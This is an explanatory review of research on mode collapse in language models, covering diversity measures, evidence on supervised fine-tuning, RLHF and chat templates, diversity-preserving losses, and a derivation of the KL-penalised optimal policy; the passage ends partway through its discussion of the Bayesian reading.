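# Mode Collapse in Language Models: Proposed Causes and Unresolved Questions

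## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its output probability on a few answers even though many others would be acceptable. For example, in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a random city anywhere in the world, and it repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. Researchers have found the effect mainly in models that have undergone post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They disagree about which part of post-training causes it and how much of the lost variety matters.

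Repeating a single prompt many times can reveal mode collapse. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Meta's open model Llama-3.1, in its raw form and in four post-trained versions, for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies from each. A fair draw would produce each of the eleven numbers about 136 times. The raw model came fairly close, with a mild lean towards 7. The post-trained versions leaned towards 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own assistant version, Llama-Instruct, chose it most of the time. On a chi-squared measure, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, the post-trained versions were roughly ten times or more further from an even spread than the raw model. In every version, the 70-billion-parameter model was further from even than the 8-billion-parameter one. Because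 7, which people also pick too often, was already the raw model's most frequent answer, post-training seems here to have strengthened an existing lean rather than created one.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

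p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes at each step compound. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 at each of twenty steps, its most likely twenty-token answer comes up about 12% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.99, the same answer comes up about 82% of the time.

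Temperature (T) is a sampling setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. Sharpening makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones rarer without changing their order. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, a higher T flattens it, and a T near zero makes the program pick the most likely token almost every time. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. At top-p 0.9, the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

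Raising the temperature makes a model's samples more varied, but it may not cure mode collapse because the added variety can include errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined single steps in the output of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and found that the token distribution had a very sharp peak and a long tail that mixed acceptable and unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature moved probability off the peak, and much of it went to tokens that spoil the sentence.

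### The stages of post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large text corpus. Post-training is all the training after that, and its stages usually run in a fixed order.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on chosen example answers. People originally wrote these examples, but now other models often do. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the "Think" version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, learned at this stage from about 2.3 million worked answers generated by two other models.

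The next stage is preference training, in which a human or machine rater sees two answers and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer a score, called its reward, then train the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods normally penalise the model for departing from a fixed reference model, typically the model as it stood after SFT. This KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) has a weight, β. The distribution that best balances reward against the penalty is exactly the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescaled so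 the probabilities sum to one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often the last stage of training. It rewards outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a mathematical answer that matches the key or a program that passes its tests. Olmo 3's RLVR stage uses no KL penalty.

This order of training stages is a convention, and developers don't always follow it. Olmo 3, for example, also has "RL-Zero" versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Olmo 3 and the similar Tülu 3 are especially useful to researchers because their developers publish the model after each stage, which the developers of the strongest commercial models do not do. Nearly all stage-by-stage evidence about mode collapse therefore comes from small open models, and applying it to GPT or Claude is an inference.

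### What the term covers

In statistics, the mode is the most likely value of a distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes mode collapse as a model favouring a narrow set of responses over all plausible ones. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France doesn't meet this definition, because there is no other plausible answer. The definition also doesn't specify a cause. GPT-5.5's answers about random cities are clearly narrow, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much of that narrowness post-training added, because they don't have access to the base model.

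The term "mode collapse" predates chatbots. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the language-model effect as an analogue of mode collapse in generative models more broadly. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can settle on a few images that the second accepts as real and never learn to produce the rest. The base version of a language model usually does have the variety, and later training makes it hard to access or keeps it from appearing in the output, so it is reasonable to ask whether it can be recovered.

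Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when developers train models over several rounds on text that earlier models generated. As Karouzos and colleagues note, the rare parts of the distribution progressively disappear. Model collapse is distinct from mode collapse. The two can occur together, since much SFT data now comes from other models, but a single round of post-training on human-written answers could produce mode collapse without model collapse.

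Mode collapse is different from repetition within one answer, where a model loops a phrase. West and Potts found that models that gave 7 over and over in separate replies avoided repeating numbers within a single reply. When asked for sequences of ten random numbers, the post-trained models most often repeated no integers, whereas three repeated integers was the most common count in true random sequences and in the base models' sequences.

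Variety can mean several things. Most of the literature, and the definition above, concerns variety across many samples from one model given the same prompt. Variety can also be measured across prompts. A model might write a different story for each request but begin them all the same way, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite a dataset of GPT-4 stories in which 59% open with "Once upon a time". A third kind is variety across models, and a user who consults only one model would never notice if different models gave similar answers. These quantities can change independently. For example, if ten models each repeated a different joke, every model would show severe collapse even though their outputs differed from one another.

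### Counting answers

For short answers the natural measure is entropy, which captures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outputs:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

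Zhang and colleagues found that a direct request to name a US state produced California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. The three terms of the entropy sum are 0.049, 0.146 and 0.012, so the entropy is about 0.21 nats and the effective number of answers is e^0.21, or about 1.2. A uniform choice among the fifty states has an entropy of 3.91 nats and an effective number of 50. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number divided by the number of valid answers, so a uniform choice scores 1 and these replies score about 0.025.

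Sampling settings change the effective number, sometimes substantially. If each state were one token and these three held all the probability, raising the temperature to 2 would cut California to 79% and raise the effective number to about 1.8. Temperature therefore still has an effect, contrary to the claim in *Generative AI mode collapse* that it becomes useless, though it is understandable that a user would say so. Setting top-p to 0.9 instead would lower the effective number to exactly 1, because California alone exceeds the 90% cutoff and the program would discard Texas and Ohio. Studies of diversity use various combinations of these settings, so their absolute figures are comparable only if the settings match.

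Fifty is also a somewhat questionable yardstick, because people don't write about the states equally often and a base model learns the frequencies of its corpus. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the frequency of state names in RedPajama, a public training corpus, as their reference. A uniform distribution is the upper limit on diversity, but the diversity lost in post-training is the gap between the base model's distribution and the collapsed one, which is smaller than the gap between the uniform distribution and the collapsed one.

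Counting distinct strings doesn't work for longer answers, because two 300-word stories almost never match word for word. A hundred near-identical stories would count as a hundred different answers. Measuring the diversity of longer texts therefore requires a definition of when two texts are the same, and the standard measures use different definitions.

The simplest measures of diversity count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Karouzos and colleagues count the distinct n-grams in a set of answers, for n from 1 to 5, and divide by the number expected from a uniform random draw. This measures lexical diversity, the variety of wording. To measure semantic diversity, the variety of meaning, researchers use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with related content have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between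 two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the average distance over all pairs gives the diversity of the set.

The Vendi score turns such similarities back into a count. For n answers, it is calculated by putting their pairwise similarities into a matrix, dividing the matrix by n, and taking the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of about 1.4 effective answers. Because the score can't exceed the number of samples, sixteen samples can show at most sixteen effective answers, however varied the model's output is.

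A more practical test for tasks with checkable answers is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Variety raises this score only when it helps to find a solution.

A model's outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, across fifteen tasks. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final versions. On a story-writing task, the Think model's embedding diversity dropped from 0.54 to 0.20 while its n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by n-grams alone, post-training made the stories more varied. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which may partly explain the low initial n-gram score. Base models are prone to loops at low temperatures, and repetition within a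 story lowers n-gram diversity just as repetition between stories does.

The same study uses a third measure, a classifier that judges whether one answer contradicts another. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think model's answers had 78% less embedding diversity than the base model's, but they still contradicted each other on balance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence.

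### When the choice of measure settles the finding

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that how varied a dataset appears depends on which answers are counted and which measure is used. The researchers collected 750 answers to "Write a metaphor about time", fifty from each of fifteen models, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across the full dataset, but 132 answers listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.9. That number alone doesn't show how the metaphors were distributed. Two equally common metaphors would give 2.0, but here one metaphor accounted for 85% of the answers and various rare ones made up the rest.

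Schaeffer and colleagues separate diversity within each model, diversity between the models' average answers, and diversity of the whole pool. They also argue that cosine similarity has no natural zero for this purpose, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a rough length. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used in 2025 to diagnose an "Artificial Hivemind". Ordinary same-prompt pairs in Jiang's data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains under the stricter comparison. Without human answers to the same prompts, it is unknown how much of this convergence is specific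 to language models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers but gave up when they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the problem, replacing the single similarity score with 25 measures of content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To find out what human readers notice, the researchers first had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form. Meaning influenced the overall ratings most, but form also contributed independently. Embedding similarity between whole answers correlated only moderately with the ratings of meaning (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding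 similarity did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. The best single predictor of those ratings was whether both answers used bulleted lists.

They then sampled at least thirty answers per prompt from each of 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they computed the average distance between answers from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs across all prompts, and combined the three:

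N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 when samples from two models differ no more than samples from one model do, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs do.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
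| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Closing formula | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models are close to interchangeable in the first row, but in the last row each has its own way of signing off, which a reader could often use to tell them apart. Qiu and colleagues describe this as models saying similar things in different words.

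The 0.905 probably overstates the agreement, though, because its random pairs mostly answer different prompts, an undemanding baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues object to. Replacing 0.895 with their distance of roughly 0.29 between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas lowers N to about 0.6. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different embedding models, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent agreement comes from the baseline. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank measures and rely on raw distances to describe change over time.

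That account complicates the earlier conclusion by Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) that models are converging. Their paper, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using embeddings alone and one answer from each model to each prompt. The average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on a broader set of real user requests.

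Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen open models from five families, one per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models shrank by 10% when measured with embeddings but grew by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence. Across all measures, the distance between models changed significantly on 21 and grew on 14 of those. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The sample contains no large commercial system, so these trends describe only the five families. Model size and architecture also varied between releases, so the comparison does not identify a cause.

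A similar split appears across training stages in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines. The embedding distance between corresponding models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, while their opening and closing formulas became less alike.

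## Collapse from supervised fine-tuning alone

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output even without a reward model. When a training set gives one example answer per prompt, the training loss is lowest if the model puts all its probability on that answer. Researchers reached this explanation after first blaming RLHF for the behaviour of a model that OpenAI had trained in another way.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

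*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares text-davinci-002, an OpenAI instruction-following model, with davinci, an older OpenAI base model. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97. Rewording the request could change text-davinci-002's most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, but the most likely number still had between about 10% and 70% of the probability.

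text-davinci-002 also gave nearly uniform answers to odd questions. When asked whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that there is no one answer to the question, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the replies soon broke down into nonsense, but they followed the same pattern until the first nonsense token.

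janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue. The text usually adjusted to the edit and then returned to nearly the same ending, once word for word. janus called these endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures. They also appeared in unusual material. In a story written in the style of the 4chan message board, about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, the narrator kept walking out early on. OpenAI's training examples probably contained nothing like it, so janus inferred that the collapse had spread well beyond the kinds of text used in fine-tuning.

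The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. In November 2022 janus added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI didn't use RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI then disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had scored 7 out of 7.

The correction made text-davinci-002 an early example of collapse after supervised fine-tuning, though its training data leaves the cause unclear. Human raters had selected many of the training answers, and Jan Leike of OpenAI said that a mix of previously trained models had written them, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning may have reproduced their narrow range of answers.

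### The 2023 comparison

In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the research company Conjecture, compared three related OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It computed the entropy of the next token for four prompts that called for a random number. Two of the prompts came from janus's post, and the others imitated a Python session and a command-line session. OpenAI's interface revealed only the most likely tokens, so the follow-up reports a range for each entropy value.

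The collapse onto 97 did not appear in the RLHF model. Across the four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two models. On a fifth prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but the researchers called this result weaker than they had hoped because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number in the range. They also ran the lawyer story ten times on the older davinci at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output, and the narrator left in six runs.

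Their explanation was that RLHF includes a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. They knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, disagreed in the comments. He had spent hours generating Japanese waka verse with both models and got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily. He ranked davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003. He also cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed that the model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match how often it is right, was much worse after post-training. But that comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning that came before it.

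Gwern's stronger point was that next-token entropy would not detect some kinds of collapse. A model can have many options at each token and still end every story in the same place, as when an OpenAI model ended every story at a wedding party. He suggested comparing the embeddings of whole outputs instead. One of the researchers replied that he had tried this but gave up because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

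The exchange did not settle the ranking of the two methods. The entropy test covered only a few prompts with one-token answers, and Gwern based his ranking on personal experience with poetry. OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002 at about the same time, which made the comparison hard to repeat. Later researchers used open models and controlled the fine-tuning themselves.

### One target answer or twenty

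The usual loss in supervised fine-tuning is cross-entropy. For a prompt x with n example answers y₁ to yₙ, it is:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | x)

When a training prompt has a single example answer, the loss is 0.69 if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. It reaches zero only at a probability of one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) observe in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a model able to produce any distribution would minimize the loss by giving the target answer probability one on every training prompt. The loss does not depend on how many other answers would be acceptable.

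Suppose the training set has twenty different answers to the same prompt. The loss is lowest when each has a probability of 5%, which gives an effective number of answers of 20. If fifteen of the twenty examples had one answer and five had another, the loss would be lowest at probabilities of 75% and 25%. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore reproduces the proportions in the training data, and with only one example per prompt, those proportions leave no variety.

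Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, traced the process one training step at a time. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the target. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the target's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, by 0.8 and lowers the other three by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The target's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.43 after this step and about 0.63 after a second.

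Li and colleagues identified two problems with this. First, each update makes every alternative to the training text less likely, even the sensible ones. If the text says "I like coffee", the update also makes "tea" less likely. Second, training keeps pushing the model toward complete certainty, so how far a model narrows depends on how long and how hard developers train it.

The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three models that had completed only pretraining, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B, on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and measured the overlap in words and phrases between different answers to the same prompt. In all three models, overlap roughly doubled or more on short stories and more than tripled on short instructions.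 A language model judge rated the outputs as better written after fine-tuning. Of three other models that had already been through some post-training, only Qwen-3-8B became less repetitive, and only on the stories, where it kept trying to reason step by step.

Word overlap compares wording, but Klypa and Cherednichenko found a similar ordering of training methods on NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to count answers that differ in meaning.

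The same pattern appears in mathematics, where a correct result usually has several valid derivations. In *TMS* (2026), fine-tuning on a single worked solution per problem raised the share of correct first attempts on the MATH benchmark but sharply reduced the entropy of the final answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own attempts, preserved substantially more entropy.

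The argument also implies that more answers per prompt should help, even without more training. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the number of answers per prompt while keeping training steps fixed. Training on several answers per prompt improved the fit to held-out reference answers.

### How narrowing spreads to unseen prompts

Training a model on one answer also affects its answers to related prompts, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Without this effect, fine-tuning would not make a model noticeably repetitive, since users rarely type a prompt that appears in the training set. If thousands of example answers share an opening, a tone or a point of view, each pushes the weights in the same direction, and the shared feature starts to appear in the model's answers generally. Where the examples differ, their effects partly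 cancel, and the model can still give varied answers.

Dierking and colleagues showed how quickly a consistent feature of fine-tuning data spreads to new questions. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose the same side every time, and held back all questions about work and family. The models chose the trained side on nearly all held-back questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift was similarly strong for work and family, and it also appeared in written answers, although training had used only multiple choice.

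The training examples in this experiment all took the same side by design, so the result shows that agreement among examples generalises. It doesn't show that a model would become equally narrow if each prompt had one answer but the answers took different sides.

### Few teachers and fixed templates

Real fine-tuning data often contains many similar answers because a few models wrote most of it. The "Think" version of Olmo 3, which learned from two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at the SFT stage, compared with 38% for the "Instruct" version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of the teachers' answers. This explanation fits the argument above, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and no run changed only the number of teachers.

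Another source of uniformity is the chat template, the fixed set of special markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. In standard fine-tuning, it surrounds every example. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five post-trained models' responses to the same requests with and without the template. One of the models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. The average embedding distance between its completions of the same short story was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. Across the five models, responses were more varied without the template in most of the 45 combinations of model and task.

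Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the difference. This matches janus's earlier observation that text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly distributed random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, but much less evenly distributed ones when the same code appeared inside a chat.

The template might narrow output by itself, or it might act as a cue that brings out everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so that removing it brings back some of the base model's behaviour. Yun and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps to separate these explanations, in which they fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.2-3B on the same instructions with and without a template.

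| Training and use | Story completion | Factual questions | Travel suggestions | Instruction following | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.365 | 0.499 | 4.21 | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Template in training only | 0.474 | 0.667 | 3.54 | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| No template in either | 0.398 | 0.716 | 4.71 | 31.4% | 43.6% |

The first three columns measure diversity, using the entropy of the places named for travel and embedding distance otherwise. The last two show accuracy, and the base model scored 18.0% and 26.2% on them.

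Removing the template only when the model was used made stories and factual answers more varied, but it lowered both accuracy scores to slightly below the base model's. Much of the extra variety probably came from disabling what the model had learned in fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned and used without a template followed instructions as well as the standard one and was still 4% to 43% more varied on eight of the nine tasks, with book recommendations the exception. The template therefore seems to have some effect of its own in one small model, but the travel column shows that the direction of this effect can depend on the task.

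### Losses designed to preserve diversity

If cross-entropy pushes too hard towards a single answer, a gentler loss on the same data should preserve more variety. Li and colleagues designed one called GEM. In its simplest form, it moves probability to the target token only from the currently most likely token, and stops once the target is the most likely. In the four-token example, it would at first leave the probabilities of the second and fourth tokens unchanged.

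The version Li and colleagues used in practice is smoother. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that it amounts to fitting a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to the data, then generating text from the unsharpened one. With two possible tokens and the sharpening temperature of 0.7 that Li and colleagues chose, a target token that the model gives a probability of 80% counts as 88% in the loss, so the push towards certainty weakens earlier.

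When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of its output was 0.42 with the cross-entropy loss and 0.76 with GEM. Two common remedies for overfitting, shrinking the weights and adding noise to the inputs, left the entropy at 0.41 and 0.43. GEM barely changed the quality of single answers, but it raised pass@100 on programming problems from 75.5% to 82.5%.

Klypa and Cherednichenko proposed that the narrowing occurs because fine-tuning makes the model forget alternatives it learned in pretraining and neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. They used GEM to counter forgetting. To counter neglect, they used focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. Their own loss, TOFU, combines GEM and focal loss. The table gives their results for OLMo-2-13B. Lower overlap means more variety, and quality is scored out of 5.

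| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, instructions | Quality, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

With TOFU, the stories were as varied as the base model's and much better written, so most of the narrowing under cross-entropy was not needed to improve the text. On instructions, TOFU undid about three quarters of the narrowing. The extra variety also helped in mathematics. For one 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k on the Minerva benchmark rose from 30.9% to 38.6%, although the average attempt became slightly less accurate.

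These results show that the loss contributes to collapse, since the data stayed the same. They are weaker evidence for forgetting and neglect in particular, because any loss that keeps a model from near-certainty will raise its entropy. For example, λ-PR (last row), an earlier loss for balancing quality and diversity, produced by far the most varied text but also the worst.

GEM does not reproduce its data faithfully either. According to the analysis by Li and colleagues, a fully trained model would learn a flattened version of the data's distribution. If 95% of the examples named California and 5% Texas, the model would name California about 89% of the time and Texas about 11%. With only one answer per prompt there is nothing to flatten, and GEM's ideal solution is as narrow as that of cross-entropy. Its benefit then depends on training ending before the model reaches that solution, which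 Klypa and Cherednichenko say normally happens.

Some developers want varied outputs after supervised fine-tuning mainly because the next stage, reinforcement learning, can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes produces. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages diversity selectively, according to how much room for exploration each token offers. After reinforcement learning, two small models fine-tuned this way scored an average of 2.06 and 1.20 points higher on eight mathematics benchmarks than the same models fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

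### Fine-tuning on broad data

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning tends towards collapse. They argue that it does not inherently reduce or increase diversity, and that enough data from a varied population will make a model as varied as that population. They measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's chance by the human one. A ratio of 1 means equal diversity, and a higher ratio means that the model is less diverse.

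For a target distribution p, with C(p) as its chance of a match and b as the model's average error, the expected ratio over repeated training runs is:

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance term measures variation between runs and always adds to narrowness. Suppose people split evenly between yes and no, and two models trained on small samples put yes at 60% and 40%. The models are right on average, but two answers from either model have a 52% chance of matching, compared with 50% for people. The squared error also adds to narrowness. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers that people favour, so a model can end up too varied. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the model's and people's chances of a match is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution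 to the model's, so the gap shrinks to zero as the fit becomes perfect.

To test this, they fine-tuned four small post-trained models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of human diversity on all three surveys. In a second test, which used human solutions to programming problems, two models started out less varied than people and the other two started out more varied. All four moved towards the human level.

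Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could reduce diversity. Qwen3.5-2B started close to human diversity on an American survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. When Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of tiny models from scratch on an artificial language, most were less diverse than the language itself. In theory, fine-tuning may not inherently raise or lower diversity, but errors from limited data seem to lower it more often than they raise it.

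The survey result is compatible with the cross-entropy argument, because surveys resemble the case of twenty varied answers. Many people answered each question, and the researchers evaluated a demographic group's answers to a question only if at least 60 of its members had responded. A typical instruction dataset has one answer per prompt, often written by a model that has already been post-trained. The objection therefore counts against the claim that imitation always narrows a model, but much less against the claim that ordinary fine-tuning data narrows it. Developers of the strongest commercial models don't publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't tell how varied it is.

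Two other projects support the view that the data determines whether fine-tuning narrows or widens a model's range of answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned base models to match distributions of answers. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the match improved in 10, stayed level in 10 and got worse in one, whereas ordinary instruction tuning made it much worse. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) started with a model that had already collapsed. The model wrote a series of solutions to each problem with its earlier attempts in the prompt, which made the later ones different. The researchers then removed the earlier attempts from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on every solution, with no reward and no check for correctness. This significantly widened the range of solutions the model produced when it answered each problem afresh.

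## The training objective and its KL penalty

The Conjecture researchers credited RLHF's KL penalty with preserving variety. Whether it does depends on which distribution best balances reward and penalty. A short calculation gives that distribution exactly, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the result.

### Reward without a penalty

Suppose a user asks for a city to visit at the weekend. The reference model suggests Paris 60% of the time, Rome 30% and Oslo 10%, and the rewards for these answers are 1, 1 and 0.9. Without a penalty, training maximises the expected reward, which is the average reward weighted by the probability of each answer:

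E[R] = Σ p(y) R(y)

The score is an average reward, so it can't exceed the highest reward, which is 1. A model reaches that score only if it never suggests Oslo. Paris and Rome both have a reward of 1, so any split between them scores equally well. If Rome's reward were 0.999 instead, the highest-scoring model would suggest Paris every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They argue that even if training sampled every possible answer and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the model that maximizes the reward would still give only the highest-reward answer.

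Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. They accept, though, that there is a case for saying a user who wants a translation or a summary needs only the best one.

### The best distribution under the penalty

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model in training and q(y) its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over the model's own answers. The penalised objective is therefore:

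J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

To find the p that maximises it, first put everything under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) [ln p(y) − ln q(y) − R(y)/β]

Since R(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), the three terms combine into one:

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln{p(y) / [q(y) exp(R(y)/β)]}

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities q(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, g:

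g(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting g into the objective leaves:

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ g)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals g, so g is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the same result.

In the travel example with β = 0.1, Paris makes up 64% of the optimal policy's answers, Rome 32% and Oslo 4%. With β = 0.01, Paris makes up 66.7% and Rome 33.3%, while Oslo appears about once in 200,000 answers.

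### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. The reference model is the prior, or the belief before the evidence. The evidence is the assumption that the answer is good according to the reward, and the factor exp(R(y)/β) measures how well each answer fits it. The optimum is the posterior, or the updated belief.

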